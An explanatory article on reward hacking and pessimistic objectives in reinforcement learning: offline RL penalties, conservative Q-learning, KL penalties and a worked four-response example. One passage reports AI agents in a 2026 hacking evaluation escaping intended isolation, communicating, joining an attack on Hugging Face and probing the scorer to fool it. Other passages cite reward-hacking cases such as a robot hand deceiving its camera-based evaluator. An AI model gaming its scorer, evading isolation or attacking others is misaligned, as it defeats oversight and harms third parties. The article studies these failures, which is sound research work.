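# Telling novel good behavior from novel bad behavior under pessimistic objectives

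## Why unfamiliar behavior is hard to judge

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behavior and making high-scoring behavior more common. The score is nearly always an imperfect measure of what the designers want. A system that searches widely enough for high scores will find behavior its designers never anticipated. Some of this behavior is a real improvement, and some only exploits a mistake in the score. Pessimistic objectives are training or selection rules that guard against such mistakes by discouraging unfamiliar behavior. They also discourage good discoveries, and researchers disagree about how avoidable this is.

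### Policies, proxies and reward hacking

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses π(y|x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y.

The true reward of a response is how good it really is by the designers' standards. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the correctness of a mathematical proof and the helpfulness of a chat reply as examples. The system has no direct access to the true reward, so it learns from a proxy reward, which is either a handwritten formula or the output of a second model, called a reward model, trained on human judgments. Usually, people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers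 then fit the reward model so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring response. A lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The reward model can then score any number of responses that no person has read.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) briefly defines reward hacking as an agent doing well on the proxy reward and poorly on the true reward. This definition has been hard to make exact. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) offered the first formal version, which calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In its example, a household robot's owner values three clean rooms equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen,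 while the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. Skalse and colleagues then prove that, if all randomized policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, where it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

Almost every proxy is hackable, so testing for hackability is not much help in deciding when to worry. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable does not settle whether the trained policy behaves well or badly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing against a trusted or initial policy, such as the model before reward training or ordinary human driving. The paper calls this the base policy, but it is more often called the reference policy. Under the paper's definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward over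 the reference policy's behavior, since otherwise nobody would have chosen it. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. In the paper's traffic simulation, average vehicle speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. The definition allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount in situations that human driving seldom or never produces.

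### Improvements and exploits

An optimizer shifts probability toward the responses that score highest on the proxy. Early on this usually helps, because the highest-scoring responses within reach are similar to the ones people compared. Later it moves the policy toward kinds of responses on which nobody has checked the proxy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a recent example, in which a language model was trained on medical questions using scores based on written rubrics. A separate "gold" score, standing in for the true reward, rose along with the proxy until about step 240, where it peaked at 31.2%. It then fell, leaving the model worse at step 600 than at step 240, while the proxy kept climbing to 72%.

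The best discoveries also lie outside the region where the proxy has been checked and found reliable, so an optimizer that stays inside it would miss them. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare two unexpected solutions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised human experts and proved pivotal. A simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues place both solutions on one spectrum and add that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them."

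In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using an automated scorer to decide whether each attempt had succeeded. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated what happened with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) at first described the aim as obtaining test solutions. METR later found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, as part of a larger effort to fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. METR also understands that the scorer would have given full marks to an agent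 that cheated to get an answer without doing the task.

The good case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct.

During training, an exploit and a breakthrough can look alike in two ways. The reference policy almost never produces either one, and the proxy scores both highly. Rarity does little to distinguish them, as Yu, Wu and Block show in *From Curiosity to Caution*. Curiosity methods in reinforcement learning train a predictor and give the system a bonus wherever the predictor errs, on the theory that unfamiliar behavior is worth exploring. Yu and colleagues subtract the same prediction error from the score, on the theory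 that unfamiliar behavior is where the reward model goes wrong. Each theory is right about some unfamiliar behavior.

### A four-response example

Suppose a model can answer a certain prompt in four ways.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 0.098 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Novel good | 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

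The reference policy earns an average true reward of 0.900 × 0.5 + 0.098 × 0.7 + 0.001 × 1.0 + 0.001 × 0.0, or about 0.52. Two responses tie for the highest proxy reward, at 1.0. A pure maximizer of the proxy that splits its choices evenly between them earns an average true reward of 0.5, slightly less than the reference policy. Someone with perfect knowledge would always pick the novel good response and earn 1.0.

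Ordinary quality checks would not reveal a problem with this proxy. Huang and colleagues measure a reward model by its mean squared error on responses drawn from the reference policy, which is only 0.001 here because the single wrong score turns up once in a thousand draws. The correlation between proxy and true reward over the same draws is about 0.88. By the definitions of Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxy is therefore a good one, and maximizing it is still reward hacking, since 0.5 is less than 0.52.

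Milder optimization improves the true reward up to a point. In best-of-N sampling, a model produces N responses and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With N = 10, the expected true reward in the example rises from 0.52 to 0.63, since ten draws usually include a careful response and seldom include anything rarer. It peaks at about 0.68 near N = 40. At N = 1,000, at least one of the two rare responses appears about 86% of the time, and the system selects the exploit in half of those cases. The expected true reward is then back down to 0.53, while the expected proxy reward is 0.96. The true reward rises and falls here as it did in the medical training run, and one bad score among the four is enough to produce this pattern.

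One measure of how far a policy has moved from its reference is coverage, which is how much probability the reference policy, or the data, gives to the desired behavior. Huang and colleagues express it as a coefficient, the average of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses from the desired policy π*, where π_ref is the reference policy. A large coefficient means poor coverage. The coefficient is 1/0.098, or about 10, if π* always gives the careful response, and 1,000 if it always gives the novel good response.

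KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) averages the logarithm of the same kind of ratio:

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The sum runs over all responses, and the result is zero when the two policies are identical. For a policy that always gives the careful response, the sum has only one nonzero term, and the divergence is ln(1/0.098), about 2.3. The divergence is ln(1,000), about 6.9, for a policy that always gives the novel good response and also for one that always gives the exploit.

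No rule that looks only at reference probability and proxy reward can treat those two responses differently, because the example assumes they have the same values for both. A real response also has content that a person, a program or another model could examine, but it is unclear how often this would distinguish the two.

### Two ways for a score to be wrong

The table gives the exploit a proxy reward of 1.0 without explaining how the mistake arose. There are two quite different possibilities.

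The reward model may have had too little data, which causes estimation error. If people label 500 responses drawn from the reference policy, the chance that none of them is the exploit is about 61%, and the reward model's score for the exploit is then extrapolated from other responses. More labels would correct this. A sample of 10,000 would include about ten instances of the exploit, people would mark them down, and the score would fall toward zero. But the amount of data needed can be large. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results on how much data a learner needs and finds that the requirement generally grows in proportion to a coverage factor and to the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times the data. If the process that collects the data never produces what the desired policy would do, the coverage factor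 is infinite, and no amount of such data guarantees improvement without further assumptions.

The other possibility is that people did look at the exploit and it fooled them. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator believed it had succeeded. More ratings from the same camera would only have made the reward model more confident. A handwritten reward formula can have the same defect even when no human has made a rating error. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, the reward for hitting green blocks along the track was recorded correctly, and the boat that circled forever hitting the same blocks did earn it. Both are cases of misspecification, in which the reward is wrong however much data there is. The scorer in the Hugging Face case had this fault too,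 since rerunning the test would not have added the missing check on how an agent got its answer.

It is tempting to hope that disagreement among several judges would expose misspecification. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why it may not. Take J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ with one another. The error of their average score has variance

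σ² · [ 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J ]

If the judges' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the variance of their average error shrinks toward zero as judges are added. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.55σ² for ten judges and still just over 0.50σ² for a thousand. The judges share the error that remains, so it doesn't make them disagree.

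Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal such a mistake. Adding any pattern of quality differences among the responses to the true quality, and subtracting the same pattern from every judge's error, leaves every score unchanged. A unanimous score of 1.0 for the exploit is therefore equally consistent with a worthless response that fools every judge and with an excellent one. They conclude that telling these apart requires either an outside measure of quality or extra assumptions about how the errors behave.

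The reward gap, which *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines as proxy minus true reward, can include both kinds of error. The paper proposes to weaken training wherever the gap is likely to be large. This aim is sensible, but if the only evidence about the gap is how uncertain a model is after seeing its data, the method will tend to catch an exploit that nobody has rated and miss one that every rater has approved. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of records with no new trials, suffers from a lack of coverage, whereas in the setting they study the reward itself is misspecified. A guarantee proved for one of these problems does not automatically apply to the other.

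Disputes about pessimistic objectives mostly concern whether existing data can separate good novel behavior from bad or new outside judgment is needed, whether behavior is safe because it looks familiar, and how much restraint reduces capability. On the last point, Yu and colleagues call some earlier restraints "too conservative to exploit additional compute."

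## The case for discounting poorly supported values: offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must choose a policy from a fixed log of past actions and rewards, so it can't check a novel action by trying it. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, online education and customer relations as typical uses. People are part of the environment in all three, which makes a realistic simulator hard to build. Experiments on real patients or students can harm them, whereas a log of normal operations can be collected without experimenting.

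A system that can keep trying actions tends to correct its overestimates, because it tries the overrated action, gets a lower reward than expected and lowers its estimate. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that an offline learner never gets that reward. Its overestimates therefore last until deployment. The field's main remedy is pessimism, which means choosing actions by a low estimate of their value. The less data there is about an action, the further this estimate falls below the plain one.

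### Why plain maximization picks lucky actions

Suppose a learner averages the logged rewards for each action and picks the action with the highest average. Each average may be unbiased, meaning correct on average over all the logs that chance could have produced. But the highest average is biased upward, because the learner is more likely to pick an action if luck has raised its average. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that it occurs at any fixed sample size, and that only estimates with a deliberate downward bias can reduce it.

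The damage is greatest when some actions have far more data than others. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) describes a choice among 1,000 actions that each pay either 1 or 0. The first pays 99% of the time, and the log holds 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 each pay 1% of the time, and the log holds one trial of each. About ten of these will have paid on their only trial, so their average is 1.0. The first action's average is almost certain to be a little lower. The maximizer therefore picks one of the lucky actions and earns 0.01 on average, when it could have earned 0.99. A million more trials of the first action would not help, because the errors are in the estimates of the other 999.

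Buckman and colleagues think the example resembles real tasks, though they admit it may look contrived. Choosing a policy for an environment with many situations is like choosing one action from an enormous number of them, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. The data often come from a few similar policies, such as expert demonstrators' policies. They add that most policies are bad and very few are good, so a policy whose estimate is high by luck is probably bad. This last claim, about how often novel behavior is good or bad, is an assumption about typical tasks that they do not prove.

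Overestimation is worse in tasks with several steps because a learner usually estimates an action's value partly from its estimate of the next situation's value. An overestimate late in a task therefore also inflates the values of the actions that lead there.

### Pessimistic value iteration

The best-known theoretical version of pessimism comes from Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, applies to a task of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It starts at the last step and works backward. At step h it does the following for every situation x and action a:

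1. It estimates the action's value from the log, as the expected immediate reward plus the value it has already computed for the situations that may follow.
2. It subtracts a penalty, Γ, that is meant to be at least as large as the error in that estimate.
3. It raises any negative result to zero and lowers any result that exceeds the most reward still obtainable, which is H − h + 1.
4. It selects the action with the highest resulting value in each situation and carries that value back to the previous step.

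The first two steps amount to

Q̂(x, a) = r̂(x, a) + (estimated value of what follows) − Γ(x, a)

where r̂ is the estimated immediate reward and Q̂ is the pessimistic value of the action. The minus sign reverses the exploration bonus of online learning. As Steier explains, an offline learner cannot collect the data that such a bonus is meant to gather, so the bonus would only lead it to choose actions with little support.

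Jin and colleagues require the penalty to be an "uncertainty quantifier", meaning that with high probability it is at least as large as the estimation error for every situation, action and step at once. When the log contains n independent trials of an action, the error in the average reward shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a natural penalty is c/√n, where the designer chooses the constant c.

The four-response example shows the effect. Suppose the log holds 1,000 trials in the same proportions as the reference policy, and c is 0.5.

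| Response | Logged trials | Average logged reward | Penalty | Pessimistic value | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.483 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 98 | 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.649 | 0.7 |
| Novel good | 1 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.0 |
| Exploit | 1 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0 |

The pessimistic objective selects the careful response, which earns a true reward of 0.7. This is higher than the pure maximizer's 0.5 and the reference policy's 0.52, but it misses the response worth 1.0.

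The careful response wins for any c between about 0.33 and 2.96. Below that range, the penalty is too small to offset the high scores of the two rare responses, so they win and the average true reward falls back to 0.5. Above it, the ordinary response wins because it has the most trials. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives a c of about 1.6, which is within this range, if the designer wants 95% confidence in all four estimates together.

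No value of c selects the novel good response without also selecting the exploit, since their counts and logged rewards are the same.

### What pessimism removes and what it still pays

Jin and colleagues divide the regret of any offline learner into three parts. Let ι(x, a) be the amount by which the learner underestimates an action. A negative ι is an overestimate. Write π̂ for the learned policy and π* for the best one. For a one-step choice, the regret is

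−E_π̂[ι] + E_π*[ι] + ( E_π*[Q̂] − E_π̂[Q̂] )

where E_π means the average over the actions that policy π takes. For longer tasks, similar terms are added up over the steps.

The first term, called spurious correlation, is the overestimation of the learned policy's actions. The log determines both the errors and the policy, and the learner tends to choose an action because its value is overestimated. If the learner chose actions independently of the errors, unbiased errors would cancel out on average.

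The second term is intrinsic uncertainty, the underestimation of the best policy's actions. The best policy does not depend on the logged data, so chance variation in the log does not affect which actions this term includes. The term is large when the log barely covers those actions.

The third term, optimization error, is the loss from failing to choose the actions with the highest estimates. It is zero or negative for a learner that always chooses them.

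The four-response log gives these values, supposing that the maximizer breaks its tie in favor of the exploit:

| Part of the regret | Maximizer choosing the exploit | Pessimist with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Optimization error | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Total regret | 1.00 | 0.30 |

All of the maximizer's loss comes from overrating the exploit. The pessimist slightly underrates the careful response it chooses, so its first term is just below zero. Its loss comes mainly from underrating the novel good response by 0.50.

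This pattern is general. If the penalty is at least as large as every error, the pessimistic value of an action never exceeds its correct value, and the first term cannot be positive. The second term is at most twice the penalty, since the estimate may already be too low by Γ before the algorithm subtracts Γ again. Jin and colleagues therefore prove that, with high probability,

regret ≤ 2 · Σ E_π*[ Γ ]

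where the sum runs over the steps of the task. Only the penalties on the best policy's own actions appear in this bound. A log can contain any number of bad actions that happened to score well, and the bound stays the same.

Jiang and Xie show that the same reasoning works with another policy in place of the best one, so the guarantee is useful even if the log misses the best behavior entirely. With c = 1.6, the pessimist's choice in the example is at most 0.32 worse than the careful response. The corresponding limit for the novel good response is 3.2, which guarantees nothing when all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

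Jin and colleagues also ask whether a better algorithm could avoid the second drawback. They answer this for linear problems, where the expected reward and the probabilities of what happens next are linear functions of known numerical features of each situation and action. The penalty depends on how well the log covers an action's features, so an untried action can still get a small penalty if it combines features that are common in the log. When the log covers the best policy's features well, regret shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of logged runs.

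They then prove that for any offline algorithm, there is some linear problem and some log for which the expected regret is at least a constant multiple of the intrinsic uncertainty. Pessimistic value iteration matches this lower bound up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps. In the worst case, then, no algorithm can avoid missing good behavior that the log barely covers, because there is too little data. Pessimism is optimal in this sense when regret is measured relative to how hard each problem is. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu, 2022) summarizes a result that, without that weighting, pessimism is only one of many rules that do equally well in the worst case.

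The general regret bound requires a valid penalty, and the linear result also requires the assumption about features. Neither requires wide exploration in the log or a learned policy that resembles the one that produced the log. The only assumption about the data, which Jin and colleagues call compliance, is that the logged rewards and outcomes come from the same process in which the learned policy will be judged.

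### Needing data on one good policy instead of all of them

Buckman and colleagues start from a more general inequality. Let f be the true value of each option and f̂ the estimate that the learner maximizes. Then

regret ≤ min over x of { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x of { f̂(x) − f(x) }

where x* is the best option. The first part is small if at least one good option exists that f̂ does not badly underestimate. The second part is small only if f̂ does not badly overestimate any option at all. Overestimates are therefore much more dangerous than underestimates, and a single large one among millions of options can ruin the choice.

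A learner without pessimism can keep the second part small only if it has enough data to know the value of every policy. Jiang and Xie call this all-policy coverage, and it can be impractical. In a task with ten steps and ten actions at each step, where every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the data would have to cover ten billion sequences.

Pessimism lets the designer trade one requirement for the other. Buckman and colleagues multiply the penalty by a number α between 0 and 1. This multiplies the part of the bound that depends on the most uncertain policy by 1 − α, and the uncertainty of the good policy by 1 + α. At α = 1 the first part disappears, and the learner needs good data on only one good policy. A hospital with careful records of a competent treatment plan could meet that condition without having tried every bad plan. However, Buckman and colleagues write that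 the optimal α generally lies between the extremes.

The penalty also has to differ between policies. Subtracting the same large amount from every policy's estimated value would make all the estimates safely low but leave the ranking unchanged.

Their experiments mostly fit this account. On a small grid of 64 squares, a learner that penalized uncertainty did well both with a little data from a good policy and with a lot of data from a worse one. In simple video games, they tested a cruder penalty for departing from the logged behavior. The learner with this penalty performed as well as the logged behavior when the data was near-optimal, and somewhat better when the data was more varied. In one game, *Freeway*, however, the pessimistic learner barely improved on imitation, while the learner without pessimism played almost perfectly after training on moderately random data.

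### Penalizing values or constraining the policy

A designer can discourage novel behavior by lowering an action's value according to how uncertain that value is or, more crudely, by penalizing the whole policy for departing from the one that produced the data. The uncertainty penalty shrinks as trials accumulate and the action's value becomes better known, but the penalty on departure stays the same however much data there is. Buckman and colleagues show that the penalty on departure is equivalent to an uncertainty penalty that assumes the largest possible uncertainty everywhere, and that an algorithm using it may never find the best policy, even with infinite data.

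They measure departure by total variation, which in a one-step problem is the amount of probability the new policy moves between actions. In the four-response log, this penalizes moving probability to the careful response and to the exploit equally. If the penalty per unit of probability moved is below 0.5, all of the ordinary response's probability moves to the two top-scoring rare responses. If it is above 0.5, the policy matches the log. No setting makes the policy favor the careful response over all the others, and a log ten times as long would give the same result.

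A practical drawback of uncertainty penalties is that someone has to estimate the uncertainty. Counting works for four responses, but not for a neural network that faces situations it has never seen twice. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the only estimate available for neural networks was the maximal, uninformative one.

Conservative Q-Learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced the same year, avoids estimating uncertainty directly. A Q-function gives the total future reward that a system expects after taking an action in a given situation. Ordinary training fits the Q-function to the logged rewards. Conservative Q-Learning adds one term to the training loss:

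α · ( average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the logged actions )

Training minimizes the loss, so this term lowers the values of actions the policy favors and raises the values of actions in the log. The two effects cancel when the policy chooses each action as often as it appears in the log. When the policy favors an action that is rare in the log, the net effect is to lower that action's value.

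Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the learned value of the policy as a whole is no higher than its true value. The guarantee does not extend to individual actions, a limit that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also stresses. Training pushes up the values of actions that are common in the log, so it may overestimate them. Kumar and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because requiring a low estimate for every action would make the method more conservative than necessary.

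In a one-step problem with no sampling error, the method lowers a policy's value by exactly α(C − 1), where C is the policy's coverage coefficient. With the log's proportions from the example and α = 0.01, always giving the careful response has an estimated value of 0.7 − 0.09 = 0.61. Always giving the novel good response has a coverage coefficient of 1,000, so its estimated value is about −9. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies C − 1 as the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard statistical distance, between the policy and the one that produced the log, and criticizes the method as too conservative.

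Kumar and colleagues contrast this method with methods that constrain the policy, because its penalty acts on values, but Buckman and colleagues group it with them, because the penalty measures distance from the logged behavior. The second description is more informative about novelty. At a fixed α, the penalty in the example depends on the proportions in the log and not on the number of trials, so a longer log does not reduce it. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for their guarantee shrinks as data accumulate, but the designer has to lower α to reduce the penalty.

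In early results, the method scored two to five times as high as previous methods on many benchmark tasks. On several datasets of human demonstrations, it was the only method tested that beat simple imitation. Later work kept the idea and tried to fix its problems. *RankQ* (2026) explains that long training can push the values of unlogged actions down without limit. Calibrated Q-Learning, a successor, keeps these values from falling below that of a reference policy. *RankQ* objects that both methods still prefer logged actions to all others, regardless of quality, and adds training that ranks actions by quality. The original method is still used as a component, for instance in *ANCHOR* (2026), which trains offline first and then continues with live trials.

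In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether offline learners need an explicit penalty. They give the example of a choice between two actions, only one of which appears in the log, where it earns a reward half the time. A learner with a large enough penalty picks the logged action forever, even if the other would always earn a reward. They instead train a policy on many models of the environment that all fit the log. After deployment, this policy briefly tries the unknown action and keeps choosing it if it earns a reward.

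On twelve simulated walking and running datasets, this method averaged a normalized score of 80.1, compared with 61.6 for Conservative Q-Learning and 83.6 for the best method with an explicit penalty. Adding a small penalty to this method barely changed its average, but the largest penalty tested cut it to 57.4. The method did worse when the logged data covered only a narrow range of behavior, and was among the best on only 3 of 15 such datasets.

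These results weaken the case for heavy penalties, but the comparison is not quite on equal terms, because the new method's advantage in the two-action example comes from fresh trials after deployment, which a strictly offline learner cannot have. The method also needs the rewards from those trials to be correct. If the unfamiliar action were an exploit that the proxy scored highly, the policy would try it, receive a high score and keep choosing it.

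### When repeated trials make an exploit look safe

Pessimistic value iteration has a version of this problem too. Its guarantee assumes compliance, so the logged reward must be the one that matters. If the log contains a proxy reward, the theorem still bounds the loss of proxy reward, but the bound may give no information about the true reward.

Suppose the log in the four-response example grows to 10,000 trials, with ten of each rare response. In the first case, one rater gave the exploit its original score of 1.0 by mistake, and raters correctly scored the other nine trials 0. The exploit's average is now 0.1, and subtracting a penalty of 0.16 puts its value below zero. The novel good response scored 1.0 in all ten trials, so its pessimistic value is 0.84, well above the careful response's 0.68. This response now has the highest value, and choosing it raises the true reward from 0.7 to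 1.0. Pessimism works at its best here because it delays choosing the novel good response only until there is enough evidence for it.

Now suppose the exploit fools every rater, or relies on a mistake in a reward formula. All ten of its trials score 1.0, so it again ties with the novel good response, this time at 0.84. Both score higher than the careful response, and the average true reward falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

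Pessimism can do worse than plain maximization. Adding two more trials of the exploit, each scored 1.0, to the original log of 1,000 trials would raise the exploit's pessimistic value to 0.71. The careful response would stay at 0.65 and the novel good response at 0.50. The pessimist would then choose the exploit every time, for a true reward of 0, while a maximizer that split its choices between the two rare responses would average 0.5. A larger c only increases the number of exploit trials needed for this to happen, to about a dozen in all when c = 1.6.

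Such exploits can easily become common in a log. An earlier system trained on the same faulty reward would produce many of them, as the *Coast Runners* boat did when it circled the same blocks. A log of its laps would give a precise estimate of the reward for circling, so the penalty would be almost zero.

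## The case for staying near a reference policy: KL penalties

A neural network's uncertainty is hard to estimate, so language model developers usually penalize distance from a reference policy instead. The reference is normally the model before reward training.

### The objective and its solution

The usual measure of distance is KL divergence. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

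where r is the proxy reward and β is a positive number that the designer chooses. A large β keeps the best policy close to the reference, and a small one lets the proxy reward dominate.

This objective has an exact solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

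Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is best, solve the formula for r, which gives r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β · D(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximum.

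GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the same result as a comparison of two responses:

ln [ π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ] = ln [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

The reference policy sets the starting odds between two responses, and the gap in their proxy rewards shifts those odds. In the four-response example, the ordinary response starts out 900 times as likely as the novel good one, but the ordinary response's proxy reward is 0.5 lower. They are equally likely when β is 0.5/ln(900), or about 0.074. At any smaller β, the novel response is more likely.

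### The reference as a prior

Korbak and Perez interpret the solution as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, or the probabilities before any evidence. The reward is the evidence, and exp(r/β) measures how strongly it supports each response. The optimal policy is the posterior, or the probabilities after the update.

Suppose the reward r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the optimal policy produces the texts that would remain if someone sampled from the reference and discarded each text with a probability equal to its chance of being offensive.

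On this reading, the penalty is useful even when the reward is perfect. Without it, the policy that maximizes reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and the model loses its variety and fluency. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that better exploration would not prevent it.

In this Bayesian reading, the formula also has a weakness, because β discounts every score by the same factor. A Bayesian who suspected the reward model of errors would discount its scores most where it had the least data. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given and admit that their account helps little in choosing settings such as β.

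### The penalty in the four-response example

The formula gives these probabilities and average rewards for the example:

| β | Ordinary | Careful | Novel good | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.900 | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.523 |
| 0.2 | 0.756 | 0.224 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.555 | 0.545 |
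| 0.09 | 0.388 | 0.390 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.689 | 0.578 |
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.106 | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.959 | 0.521 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

As β falls, the true reward rises to a peak of about 0.578 near β = 0.09 and then drops toward 0.5. Best-of-N sampling reached 0.68 on the same example. The KL solution does worse because it depends on the size of each gap in proxy reward, and the rare responses score 0.5 above the ordinary one while the careful response scores only 0.2 above it. When β is low enough to make the careful response as likely as the ordinary one, the probability of each rare response has grown 111-fold. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores and can multiply a response's probability by at most N, which is 40 where its true reward peaks.

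The novel good response and the exploit have equal probabilities in every row. In the formula for two responses, the first term on the right is zero because their reference probabilities are equal, and the second is zero because their proxy rewards are equal, so the two responses are equally likely at every β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues conclude more generally that any two responses with the same proxy reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference, whatever β is. So a correct but unusual proof never becomes more likely relative to a correct and familiar one if both score 1. They propose raising the scores of rare responses that already pass some quality threshold until all responses that pass it are equally likely. This helps when the scores are right, but in the example, a threshold of 0.6 would make the exploit as likely as the careful response.

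The same reasoning applies to automated checkers that mark each answer right or wrong. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe the KL solution as a filter. It makes accepted answers more common, but for each prompt and at every β, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is the same as under the reference policy.

Real training departs from this solution because all prompts share one set of model parameters, so an update made for one prompt changes the answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen studied this effect with a small model doing single-digit multiplication, mostly with no KL term. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, since every other problem penalized that answer.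 When the same wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16%, though it varied widely between runs and the median was below the starting level. With a larger learning rate, this shared wrong answer took over in most cases. Shared parameters can thus lead training to favor either the correct answer or the exploit, even though the checker accepts both, depending on how widely the exploit works and on the training settings.

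### Why such a crude penalty is worth having

The penalty requires very little. Korbak and colleagues show that a designer can fold it into the reward by replacing r(y) with

r(y) + β · [ ln π_ref(y) − ln π(y) ]

A language model already computes the probability of each token it produces, so the only extra work for a KL penalty is to run the reference model on the same text. Nobody has to collect more ratings, train several reward models or predict where the scores will be wrong.

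It also limits how much more likely any single response can become. If all proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, the solution cannot multiply a response's reference probability by more than exp(1/β), which is about 148 at β = 0.2. A disastrous response that the reference produces once in a trillion tries would still have a probability below about 1.5 in ten billion, even if its proxy reward were 1.

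This protection does not depend on the proxy being right, which is an advantage over uncertainty penalties, which weaken as an exploit fools more raters. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.2, the exploit in the example has a probability of about 1%, however many raters it fools. This is a strong argument for KL penalties when a designer worries mainly about rare catastrophes and knows little about the reward model's faults.

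But the limit weakens quickly as β falls. At β = 0.05, it allows a response to become 485 million times as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value, at which a lead of 0.1 in proxy reward multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. The exact solution at such a β is almost the same as pure maximization. If models trained this way stay near their reference, it is probably because training ends long before it reaches that solution.

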